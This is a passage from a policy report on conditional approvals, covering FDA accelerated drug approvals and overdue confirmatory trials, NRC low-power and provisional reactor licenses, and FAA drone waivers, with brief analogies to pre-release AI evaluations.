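Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance program for older adults, received drugs for 90 cancer indications during the early-access period. They used survival results from trials to model how much longer these patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment. The estimated gain was 76,164 years of life in total, or about five months per patient. Three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of that gain. About 80% of the patients received drugs for indications that later converted to regular approval,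 but only 45% received a drug that lengthened survival. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life gained.

Supporters can reasonably answer that nobody knew in advance which three approvals would matter most. Some also argue that trials miss benefits visible in ordinary care. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better outcomes for most of the early-approved drugs it covered than for existing treatments. Several of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. Patients who receive a new drug in ordinary care may also differ from those who don't.

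Critics object to how often the FDA approves drugs on early evidence when patients have other choices, more than to the practice itself. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, a study of US cancer patients, found that they were most willing to accept uncertainty when no alternative existed and least willing when similar drugs were already available. Yet the FDA generally doesn't count a drug with only accelerated approval as an available therapy, so it can approve several similar drugs for the same disease on early evidence.

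Closing the accelerated approval pathway would not necessarily raise the standard of evidence. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 US cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025. Tumor response, a surrogate endpoint, was the main endpoint for 10% of approvals in the first five years and about 43% in the last five. Most of the recent approvals based on surrogate endpoints were regular ones, which carry none of the confirmatory requirements of accelerated approval. The researchers want the FDA to use accelerated approval more, because it at least requires the manufacturer to find out whether the drug works.

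### AI evaluations as surrogates

A pre-release test of an AI model is also a surrogate, for the model's behavior in use. Like a drug surrogate, it may predict the real outcome poorly, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Accelerated approval uses surrogates mainly to predict a drug's benefit and requires separate evidence of safety, whereas pre-release AI tests often have to serve as surrogates for safety.

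## Enforcing the studies owed after a conditional drug approval

A company with an accelerated approval owes the FDA a confirmatory trial of a drug it is already selling. If the trial fails, the company may lose those sales, so it has a financial reason to finish late.

### Why trials fall behind

Suppose the drug earns R a year and the trial has a probability q of succeeding. Delaying the trial by a year brings in another year of sales if the drug doesn't work, and makes no difference to sales if it does. Delay is therefore worth (1 − q)R a year on average. For a drug that earns $500 million a year and has an even chance of failing, that is $250 million. Full approval often adds little to offset this, since many doctors already prescribe the drug as if it had full approval. The company has more to gain from finishing the trial if insurers restrict the drug until its benefit is confirmed,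 or if the trial could allow the company to sell the drug to a larger group of patients.

Patients have a reason to stay out of the trial, because they can get the new drug on prescription and might receive a placebo or the older treatment if they enrolled. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that enrollment typically declines once a drug is on sale. The problem is worse for rare diseases. The company behind Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, stopped recruiting for its confirmatory trial because it could not find enough participants, according to Pharmaceutical Executive.

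Required safety studies also fall behind, including for drugs with ordinary approval. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were too limited. The agency required the manufacturer to run a further safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the study had enrolled 21 by the fall of 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was supposed to measure.

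### How many trials are late

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found that, of 104 drugs with accelerated approval and unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had missed the original completion date for their trials, four of them by more than five years. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials, according to a later HHS OIG review, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025).

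More recently, *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, identified 24 confirmatory studies that the FDA's database still listed as ongoing or delayed, although their final reports were due before December 31, 2025. Twenty were for cancer drugs. As of January 2026, the median delay was about 4.6 months, but seven studies were more than a year late and the longest delay was 59 months. These figures don't show that delays have become less common since 2022, because the inspector general counted drugs with late trials, while Dardouri and DiStefano counted late reports.

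They also estimated how many Americans each late study affects. For each drug, they started from published figures for the disease and narrowed them to patients with the right stage, mutation and treatment history. The estimates range from about 334 people for a treatment for synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, to between 33,700 and 36,500 for adagrasib, a lung cancer drug. These are the patients who qualify for each drug, so fewer people probably took it. They left out drugs for infectious diseases, which often have very broad eligibility.

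Use of conditionally approved drugs can still be high. RAPS's *Study* describes research on three cancer drugs whose approvals later ended because of negative trials. Before the withdrawals, more than a quarter of patients with one of five cancers received an accelerated-approval drug instead of standard care.

### Makena, from approval to removal

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the first trial, fewer of the women who took it delivered before 37 weeks, but the researchers had not designed the trial to show whether their babies were healthier. According to HHS OIG, several FDA reviewers still opposed approval after a second round of review. The statistical reviewer was troubled by the lack of a second trial but eventually agreed that a confirmatory trial after approval could settle most of the remaining concerns.

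The main dates appear in Witten's *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (2023) and the FDA's notice of its final decision (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 3, 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial shows no effect on early births or on the babies' health, and advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 5, 2020 | The FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal |
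| October 14, 2020 | The company requests a hearing |
| August 18, 2021 | The FDA grants the request |
| October 17–19, 2022 | The FDA holds the hearing, and advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
| January 19, 2023 | The presiding officer, Celia Witten, submits her report |
| April 6, 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and eight generic versions |

The company, Covis, accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies, but argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and that Makena might still help women at higher risk. This was reasonable, and the FDA could test it because the second trial was nearly four times as large as the first. Agency staff found no effect in any subgroup they examined, including women with several risk factors. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* concludes that without evidence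 of effectiveness, "no level of risk is justified."

Removing Makena from the market took 30 months from the formal proposal, and doctors could prescribe it throughout. Most of that time was spent on the FDA's procedure. The company requested a hearing within nine days of the proposal and submitted its evidence within two months. The agency then took until the following August to grant the hearing and another 14 months to hold it, while the two sides argued over documents and officials assembled a committee.

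Such a delay was not inevitable under the older rules. When Genentech fought the withdrawal of Avastin's breast cancer approval, the process took 11 months. Four confirmatory trials had failed by then, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that many people in the field see the case as an example of the system working.

An approval can also end before anyone learns whether the drug works. In 2022 Medicare limited its coverage of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) to patients in certain clinical trials. In 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of non-cancer approvals that have ended, dates the withdrawal to November 1, 2024. Medicare's decision kept many patients from an expensive, unproven drug, but no completed trial settled whether it helped.

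### Approvals that outlast a failed trial

IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) explains that the FDA's cancer center calls an approval "dangling" if the confirmatory trial did not verify a benefit but the drug stays approved. In April 2021 the agency asked its advisers to review six such approvals for cancer immunotherapies, and several companies gave up approvals before the meeting. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counted at least 25 cancer drugs or uses that companies pulled, or that the FDA asked them to pull, from 2020 to about the start of 2024. It found no comparable effort outside cancer.

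Some conditional approvals are still unresolved. The FDA refused full approval to Amgen's lung cancer drug Lumakras, for example, but kept its accelerated approval in place and ordered another confirmatory trial, due by February 2028.

The law allows the FDA to withdraw a drug after a failed trial but does not require it to. The agency's commissioner has defended its "tremendous latitude" over accelerated approvals by citing the complexity of the reviews and the expertise they require. There is a good argument for judging each case separately, since automatic withdrawal would sometimes take away an effective drug. A trial can fail because it mixed patients the drug helps with patients it doesn't. The confirmatory trial of romidepsin, a lymphoma drug, covered a varied group of patients, and there was some evidence that the drug worked in certain subtypes of the disease.

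However, waiting too long to act harms patients. In 2024 Ocaliva's confirmatory evidence showed no reduction in deaths or liver transplants, although a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial looked better. The FDA denied full approval but let the company keep selling the drug while the agency considered more data. In 2025 the FDA identified further safety problems and asked the company to withdraw Ocaliva, which it did that November.

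Unresolved approvals can also weaken the standard for later drugs. HHS OIG found that the FDA cited its approval of eteplirsen when approving three more drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, all with similarly small effects on the same surrogate. One reviewer doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier decisions. Eteplirsen's own confirmatory trial, due in 2021, was still unfinished in 2024. In November 2025 Sarepta, which makes eteplirsen, published confirmatory results for two related drugs. After 96 weeks, patients on the drugs were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. Sarepta still plans to seek full approval, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

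### What Congress changed in 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which became law on December 29, 2022, gave the FDA several new ways to enforce confirmatory trials. It did not apply to withdrawals already in progress, so the withdrawal of Makena continued under the old rules.

The most important change lets the FDA require a trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Under draft guidance that the agency issued in January 2025, the trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must make timely completion likely, and enrollment must have started (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Accelerated approval*). This gets patients into the trial before they can obtain the drug elsewhere. A company can also no longer put off starting the trial until sales begin, although it can still let the trial slow down afterwards.

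The FDA allows exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans, and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients in the required trial. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive only if the agency approved Forzinity. A strict rule that enrollment begin before approval might therefore have prevented the trial.

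FDORA also lets the FDA set conditions for a trial's progress, such as enrollment targets and completion dates. The agency set deadlines before the law, but missing them can now be grounds for expedited withdrawal. Xpovio, a drug approved for a type of lymphoma in June 2020, shows that a deadline can achieve little without enforcement. Its manufacturer, Karyopharm, had to submit a final report on different doses by October 2023. According to a letter from the FDA, that requirement was still open in April 2026, when the agency released Karyopharm from it because the company had given up the lymphoma approval.

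Companies must now report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA can therefore learn of a stalled trial sooner, but it still has to decide whether to act.

For contested cases, FDORA replaced the kind of hearing held for Makena with a shorter process. The company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment. The FDA has to consult an advisory committee only if the company asks and no committee has already advised on the issue. The agency has used the process against one company that resisted, the maker of the multiple myeloma drug Pepaxto. In the confirmatory trial, more patients died on Pepaxto than in the comparison group. The FDA withdrew the drug in February 2024, seven months after proposing the withdrawal. Avastin's withdrawal took 11 months, but the evidence of harm made Pepaxto's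 case more urgent.

Finally, Congress made it a prohibited act for a company to neglect a required trial or its progress reports, which allows the government to seek an injunction or bring criminal charges. If a trial is late, the government would have to show that the company lacked "due diligence." IntuitionLabs notes that this term had been in the rules since 1992 without the FDA defining it. A company can often blame slow enrollment, sometimes correctly.

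### What has happened since

In January 2025 the inspector general published a review of 24 accelerated approvals, which found problems with three of them, the approvals of aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena. The reviewers chose ten of the 24 because people they interviewed had raised concerns, and picked the other 14 at random, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often the FDA makes questionable approvals.

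The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its new internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The agency disagreed, and the recommendation was closed without action in May 2026, according to HHS OIG. The FDA accepted a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

Withdrawals have become faster. Companies or the FDA took an average of 9.5 years to withdraw cancer uses approved from 1992 to 2013, and 3.2 years to withdraw those approved from 2014 to 2024. Part of this drop is a statistical artifact, since a drug approved in 2020 could not have taken 9.5 years to withdraw by 2024. FDORA also cannot explain all of the change, because the wave of cancer withdrawals began two years before the law passed. The wave then subsided. The FDA's removal of Xpovio's lymphoma use on April 30, 2026, was the first cancer withdrawal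 since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026).

Two more cancer withdrawals followed in 2026. Zepzelca had received accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumors. In the confirmatory trial of 724 people, patients who took Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The company announced the result on June 12 and the approval ended on September 30, less than four months later, but patients had been taking the drug for six years.

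Tazverik, approved in 2020 for two cancers, turned out to be more harmful than the early evidence had indicated. At approval, about 1.7% of patients were known to develop new blood cancers. In a later randomized trial, 18 of 318 patients on Tazverik (5.7%) developed them, compared with none in the comparison group. Three of the 18 died. The manufacturer, Ipsen, stopped treatment in the trial and moved to withdraw the drug from the US market, according to an FDA alert. A trial meant to test a drug's benefit can therefore also be the best source of evidence on its safety, so delaying the trial can also delay the discovery of harm.

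The companies agreed to all three of these cancer withdrawals. FDORA may have encouraged them to agree, since a company that expects to lose quickly has less reason to fight, but companies usually agreed to withdrawals before the law too.

Outside cancer, the FDA acted more abruptly against Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the agency demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping it, without using the normal withdrawal procedure. Families protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could still walk. On January 12, 2026, it formally ended the accelerated approval for patients who could not walk, about 19 months after granting it.

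### What doctors do before the regulator acts

Doctors can respond to a failed trial without waiting for the FDA. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a study of four withdrawn cancer approvals by Catherine Hwang and colleagues, who used data on 762,752 patients. The drugs stayed on the market for other diseases, so doctors could still prescribe them for the withdrawn uses.

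For three of the four approvals, monthly use was rising until a negative trial result or safety warning, then fell by 344 per million patients for romidepsin, 63 for idelalisib (another lymphoma drug) and 28 for atezolizumab in breast cancer. Hwang and colleagues concluded that doctors responded quickly to failed trials, although formal withdrawal took between 1 and 47 months. Insurers may have caused some of the fall by refusing to pay. The study covered only commercially insured patients, included few users of the drugs and could not separate the effects of the trial results from those of other events.

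If the pattern holds more widely, an unfinished trial may do more harm than a slow withdrawal. Doctors and insurers can respond to a negative result even if the FDA doesn't, but they have no result until the trial finishes.

### Permissions that lapse

A conditional authorization in the European Union lasts only one year, unlike a US accelerated approval. The company must apply for renewal and report on the studies it owes at least six months before the authorization expires. If the company applies in time, the authorization remains valid until the European Commission decides.

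In practice, Europe can renew a conditional authorization many times. It conditionally authorized Translarna, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2014. The drug missed the main goal of later trials, but regulators kept renewing the authorization. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee first recommended against renewal in September 2023. After appeals and a request from the European Commission to reconsider, the authorization ended in March 2025.

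The European Commission decided to revoke Ocaliva's conditional authorization in 2024, over a year before the drug left the US market. But this was a revocation, as MedCity News reports, so even in Europe the regulator actively decided to end the permission.

Japan allows longer terms for regenerative products, such as cell and gene therapies. Since 2014 it has been able to approve them for up to seven years if they appear safe and are likely to work. The company must collect further data and apply for full approval before the term ends. Two products lost their approvals in 2024. One was HeartSheet, a treatment for severe heart failure made from a patient's own muscle cells, which Japan had approved in 2015 after a trial of seven patients. Regulators extended its five-year term, and in 2024 an expert panel concluded that the company had not shown that the treatment worked. The other was Collategene,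 a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries. Its manufacturer withdrew the application for full approval after data from ordinary use did not reproduce the earlier results.

Expiry changes the company's incentives more than a threat of withdrawal does. Finishing a year late gains the company (1 − q)R on average. Suppose there is a chance k that the regulator responds by ending the approval after that year, and that later sales are worth V if the drug works. The threat then costs the company kqV, and deters delay only if

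k > (1 − q)R / (qV).

If later sales are worth five times a year's sales and the trial has a 50% chance of success, k must be above 20%. If the trial has a 20% chance, k must be above 80%. If the chance of success is below one in six, even certain withdrawal a year later would not be enough. The threat of withdrawal is weakest for the drugs most likely to fail, because their makers have little future revenue to lose.

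If the approval instead expires on the day the trial is due, the company gains no extra sales by finishing the trial late, whatever the trial's chance of success. But this works only if the company believes the regulator will refuse an extension. Regulators often have good reasons to grant one. If a trial in a rare disease recruits slowly, for example, a strict deadline could take an effective drug away from patients.

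Expiry is therefore the better default for enforcement, provided that each renewal depends on progress the regulator specified beforehand. The European and Japanese cases suggest that an end date alone does little to speed up removal. HeartSheet kept its approval for about nine years, compared with six for Zepzelca. Requiring the trial to enroll patients before sales begin may matter more, because it addresses both slow recruitment and the company's incentive to delay. Regulators could combine the two by approving a drug only once its trial is recruiting and ending the approval if the results don't arrive on time.

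## Low-power and provisional licenses for nuclear reactors

US nuclear regulators can let the owner of a new reactor start it but hold it to a few percent of full power until they have settled the remaining questions. The FDA, by contrast, rarely limits how many patients can take a drug that it has approved early. Nuclear regulators have also issued provisional licenses with no cap on power, and one lasted 22 years.

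### From fuel loading to full power

Traditionally, a company needs one permit to build a nuclear plant and a separate license to operate it. When construction is nearly complete, workers load uranium fuel into the core. Operators then withdraw the control rods, which absorb neutrons, until the reactor reaches criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. A reactor can be critical while producing almost no heat. The operators next run tests at low power, then raise the power in steps and run more tests at each one.

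The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, described low-power testing in *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988). Engineers measure how neutrons spread through the core, how the chain reaction responds to water temperature and how strongly the control rods suppress it. They also check the instruments that trigger protective systems, and operators practice on the real controls. Many tests need less than 1% of full power. Tests at the highest levels, typically 3% to 4%, take a day or two. The NRC expected a reactor to spend at most a few weeks near 5%.

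### Why low power limits the hazard

Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments called fission products, which are the main danger to the public if they escape. They also keep producing heat, called decay heat, after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails, decay heat can melt the fuel and release the fission products.

Suppose a reactor runs for a time T at a fraction f of full power. The amount of a fission product with half-life h, as a share of the most that full-power operation could build up, is about

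f(1 − 2^(−T/h)).

Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so two weeks at 5% power builds up about 3.5% of the maximum reached at full power. Cesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and builds up much more slowly, so two weeks at 5% power produces only about 0.1% as much as two years at full power.

Opponents of the 1988 rule objected that dangerous amounts of fission products would build up within 8 to 40 days at 5% power. The NRC agreed that some would build up, but calculated that even continuous operation at 5% would cut the inventory that matters for public health by a factor of about 20 compared with full power. The formula partly supports both sides, because iodine-131 nears its maximum within weeks, but at 5% power that maximum is a twentieth of what it would be at full power.

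Decay heat drops by a similar factor. A standard approximation is

H = 0.0622P(t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)),

where P is the power before shutdown, T is how long the reactor ran and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. Take a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. Ten hours after shutdown, its decay heat is about 17 megawatts if it ran for a year at full power, and about 0.6 megawatts if it ran for two weeks at 5%. Boiling off about 4 gallons of water a minute would remove the smaller amount. The NRC's own estimate for a typical reactor was less than 10 gallons a minute, which the plant's ordinary water supply could easily provide. Even in the worst case, the agency expected operators to have at least 10 hours to act.

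Low-power operation limits the hazard only if the reactor has little history of high power, and its physics and automatic shutdown systems keep the power from jumping far above the limit. The reactor at Chernobyl was at low power when the accident began in 1986, but the NRC argued that it already held a large inventory of fission products from running at full power. Its design also let the power surge as cooling water turned to steam, an effect that is generally absent or weak in US reactors.

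### What a low-power license requires

Licensing hearings can take years. Under 10 CFR 50.57(c) (eCFR, *Issuance of operating license*), a company can ask to run a reactor at low power while a hearing on full power is pending. The NRC must still find that construction is substantially complete, that there is reasonable assurance the activity will not endanger the public, and that the company is qualified to carry it out. Opponents can contest any finding relevant to low-power operation, and the presiding officer must rule on the disputed points first. The company bears the burden of proof, but it only has to show that the plant is safe for the activity it wants to begin.

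The rule defines low-power testing as operation at up to 1% of full power, but also allows further operation below full power. In practice the limit is 5%. According to an NRC appeal decision in the Seabrook case, "low-power license" is a customary term that does not appear in the regulations.

The main concession is that the NRC allows low-power testing without first reviewing most of the plans for evacuating or warning the surrounding public. It still reviews the emergency plan for the site itself beforehand. The security requirements and most requirements for safety systems are the same at 5% power as at full power.

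Congress once allowed a fuller version of staged approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Temporary operating license* provision, a company could start operating a reactor at no more than 5% of full power and then petition for each higher level before its hearing ended. The NRC had to find that the company met every legal requirement except completion of the hearing. Its authority to issue these licenses expired at the end of 1983.

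### Diablo Canyon

On September 21, 1981, the NRC authorized fuel loading and low-power testing at Unit 1 of Diablo Canyon in California. A week later the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported an error in the plant's earthquake design, caused by a reversed set of blueprints. Further checks found more errors and serious weaknesses in how the company controlled its contractors' work. *Order Suspending License* (1981) suspended the license on November 19, with immediate effect, and let the company demand a hearing afterwards. The FDA, by contrast, had to hold a hearing before it could withdraw its approval of Makena.

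Commissioner Thomas Roberts supported the order to recheck the design but dissented from the immediate suspension. PG&E had not loaded any fuel and had promised in writing not to do so without the NRC staff's agreement. Roberts was right that the immediate risk was minimal. But for the same reason, suspending the license placed little burden on PG&E, and it meant the NRC did not have to rely on the company's promise.

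Rechecking and modifying the design took more than two million person-hours, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1984 opinion in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC reinstated the license in three steps between November 1983 and April 1984 and approved full power that August. A court order delayed the full-power license until October 31.

PG&E found the first of the errors at Diablo Canyon during a design review, according to a 1981 briefing to the NRC. Low-power testing could not have revealed the errors, because running a reactor at 5% power does not show whether its pipes would survive an earthquake.

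### Shoreham and Seabrook

In June 1985 an NRC licensing board authorized low-power testing at Shoreham, on Long Island. Suffolk County and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, went to court, arguing that the NRC should first have studied the possibility that the plant would never get a full-power license, since it had no evacuation plan. On July 3, 1985, the court refused to block the license (*Cuomo v. NRC*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1985). In 1987 it dismissed the challenge as moot because the testing had already taken place (*Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1987).

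Shoreham's owner got a full-power license in 1989, but by then it had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never ran commercially. Testing had produced only about as much energy as two days at full power, but it still made the fuel and parts of the reactor radioactive. This made the plant more expensive to dismantle, because workers had to remove contaminated parts and the new owner had to find another plant to take the fuel.

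Suppose full-power operation follows with probability q, early testing then saves an amount D by avoiding delay, and contamination otherwise adds C to the cost of dismantling. Early testing is worthwhile only if

qD > (1 − q)C.

If C is four times D, q must be above 80%. The power limit protected Shoreham's neighbors from a severe accident, but it could not prevent the loss from contamination, because even brief operation makes a clean reactor radioactive.

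The NRC took some account of this problem at Seabrook, in New Hampshire, when it authorized low-power operation on December 21, 1988, on condition that the owners set up a fund for dismantling the plant. Its staff reported on May 3, 1989, that the owners had met the conditions, as opponents noted in their *Interveners' Motion for a Stay of Low Power Operation* (1989). Testing began that June. In one test, the operators didn't promptly shut the reactor down when a water level dropped below the point at which their instructions required it. The NRC halted testing while it investigated.

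Seabrook received its full-power license in March 1990 and began commercial operation that August. Some emergency-planning questions were still open. According to a memo to the NRC commissioners, an appeals court accepted the agency's view that these questions were not significant for the plant.

### Provisional operating licenses

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, also used provisional operating licenses, which were meant to limit how long a new plant could run rather than its power level. A provisional license let the plant operate for an initial term, usually about 18 months, before the agency decided on a full-term license of up to 40 years.

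Provisional licenses could remain in force long after their expiry dates. Under US administrative law, if a company applies for a new license before its old one expires, the old one generally stays in force until the agency decides. Europe's conditional drug authorizations have a similar rule. Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, got its provisional license in 1969 and its full-term license in 1991. Ginna, in New York, held a provisional license from 1969 to 1984. In January 1982, a tube burst in one of Ginna's steam generators, and some radioactive steam escaped. The plant restarted that spring and stayed on its provisional license for more than two years afterwards.

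Meanwhile, safety standards had become stricter. In 1977 the NRC began the Systematic Evaluation Program, which compared about ten of the oldest plants, including Oyster Creek and Ginna, with current requirements on up to 137 topics. For each gap, the agency decided whether the owner had to change the plant. The program gave the NRC a set list of questions to answer before it issued a full-term license, but the NRC could also cite it as a reason not to act sooner. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked for a license review of San Onofre 1, another old reactor, the NRC staff answered that the program's earthquake review essentially met his concerns.

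Because nothing forced a final decision, a provisional license was in practice much like a full-term one. The plant could run at full power, and the NRC could order changes or suspend operation under either license. Closing a plant because the agency was slow to finish its review would have been unreasonable, particularly if the plant seemed safe. A better default might have been to lower the permitted power after a missed deadline, which would have let the plant keep running but given its owner a reason to press for a decision.

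### Combined licenses and the reactor pilot program

Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The agency approves the tests and acceptance criteria before construction begins, and must find that the plant meets the criteria before workers load fuel. If opponents obtain a hearing on whether the plant meets them, the NRC can allow interim operation while the hearing continues. Because the exit criteria are fixed years in advance, it is harder for an unfinished review to drag on. The agency's new Part 53, another set of rules for licensing commercial reactors, also provides for combined licenses, according to the text published by Lexaris.

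Test reactors in the Department of Energy's Reactor Pilot Program do not need an NRC license. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the energy secretary to approve at least three of them, with the goal that they reach criticality by July 4, 2026. Participating companies pay to build, test and dismantle their reactors, and the department promised them a fast track to an NRC license, according to Nuclear News' *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs* (2025).

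The program met its deadline. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Antares's Mark-0 went critical in Idaho on June 4, and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed in Utah on June 18. The department counted Deployable Energy's Unity, which went critical on June 30, as the third reactor, although it belonged to a separate initiative. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X became the pilot program's third reactor on July 4, according to the department. Oklo's Groves reactor went critical in Texas on August 5 (*Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026)).

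At least the first four of these were zero-power tests. Mark-0 produced essentially no measurable energy and had no equipment for removing heat or generating electricity, according to Nuclear News' *Antares achieves zero-power criticality at INL* (2026). The test checked the physics of the core, the controls and the supply chain. According to POWER Magazine, Antares plans to run Mark-0's successor, Mark-1, at full power in 2027, which would show how the reactor responds to heat and how the core works with the power equipment. Patel's *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (2026) reports that the design had completed an initial step in the department's review by late October 2026.

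The department also relaxed the standards for these reactors. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had cut more than 750 pages from its safety and security orders, about two-thirds of the total, and shared the new versions with the companies before making them public. The new orders no longer require operators to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, thought this principle was worth reconsidering but objected to the secrecy. The department said the changes removed unnecessary burdens without jeopardizing safety. It published the orders in early 2026, after NPR requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

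An order to approve at least three reactors by a fixed date pressures reviewers to say yes, which is hard to reconcile with affirmative safety. A zero-power test poses little danger because it creates very few fission products. Weak rules matter much more once the reactors run at full power. The tests may also affect later NRC decisions, because a rule the NRC finalized on October 22, 2026, lets commercial applicants use data from reactors tested under the energy and defense departments (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Zero-power data can support claims about the chain reaction, but not about cooling at full power.

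### A measured quantity that bounds the harm

Low-power testing works because operators can measure power continuously, and because power and running time together limit how much radioactive material an accident could release. The NRC can therefore calculate the worst case before it permits the test. Some properties of the core that engineers measure at 1% power also help predict how it will behave at full power. A cap on the number of users of an AI system, by contrast, limits harm only if the harm each user can do is limited, which is doubtful for some systems.

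Even for reactors, some harms do not depend on power. A thief can steal uranium from a reactor that has never run, and several of the new designs use more highly enriched fuel, which could make them more attractive targets. The NRC requires a plant to have full security before low-power testing begins. The Department of Energy, however, replaced more than 500 pages of security directives with a 23-page order for its new reactors. The department told NPR that it had removed nothing significant to security, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the general requirements left companies free to set their own standards.

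## Step-by-step permission for drones and driverless cars

Regulators have limited where and when drones and driverless cars operate, required a person to be ready to step in, and relaxed those conditions one at a time. They have done this because these vehicles have no equivalent of a reactor's power level, which limits how much harm a reactor can do.

### Flying drones out of sight

Since 2016, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule called Part 107 has let people fly drones under 55 pounds without individual approval, provided that the pilot or a designated observer can see the drone. Drone pilots avoid other aircraft by watching the sky, so anyone who wants to fly farther needs a waiver. *Drones* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that applicants must describe the flight, analyze each hazard and explain how they will reduce it. FAA officials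 told the auditors that applicants are responsible for showing an equivalent level of safety.

The FAA's early permissions usually required people on the ground to watch the airspace. Police and fire departments can now fly without these observers if the drone stays in sheltered airspace, where crewed aircraft seldom fly. Under the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), sheltered airspace generally means no higher than 200 feet, or close to a building or other obstruction. The drone must also carry a warning light, and its operator must receive the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. Flying in the open at up to 400 feet requires equipment, such as radar, cameras or microphones, that can also detect aircraft not broadcasting their position.

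The police in Chula Vista, California, who send drones to emergency calls, went through many of these steps. They began in October 2018 with flights of up to a mile from the roof of their headquarters. In 2019 the FAA extended the radius to three miles and allowed a second launch site, which put roughly a third of the city within reach. A separate waiver in 2020 allowed low flights just out of the operator's sight, according to Government Fleet's *Calif. City's PD Drone Program First in Nation to Receive FAA Approval* (2020). In March 2021 the FAA let the department launch from anywhere in the city, according to the Chula Vista Police Department (2026). The FAA was much slower to drop the requirement for a human lookout. Two years later, police chief Kennedy (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Roxana Kennedy* that the department still had to keep a pilot at every launch site to watch the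 airspace.

The FAA turned down most early requests for waivers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) that the FAA had rejected 73% of requests for operations such as flying over people or out of sight. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, the FAA received 17,098 requests for Part 107 waivers of all kinds, approved about 20% and denied about 63%. Officials told GAO that most of the denied applications were incomplete. Applicants complained that the FAA would not say what would be enough for approval.

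Approval became much faster once the FAA specified acceptable precautions in advance. A 2023 template for emergency services cut the wait from more than six months to a few days, according to DroneXL (2023). The FAA simplified the process again in April 2025, and more than 1,000 public safety agencies received waivers in the next ten months, compared with 976 waivers in the previous seven years. DroneXL (2026) took these figures from records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

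### From waivers to a general rule

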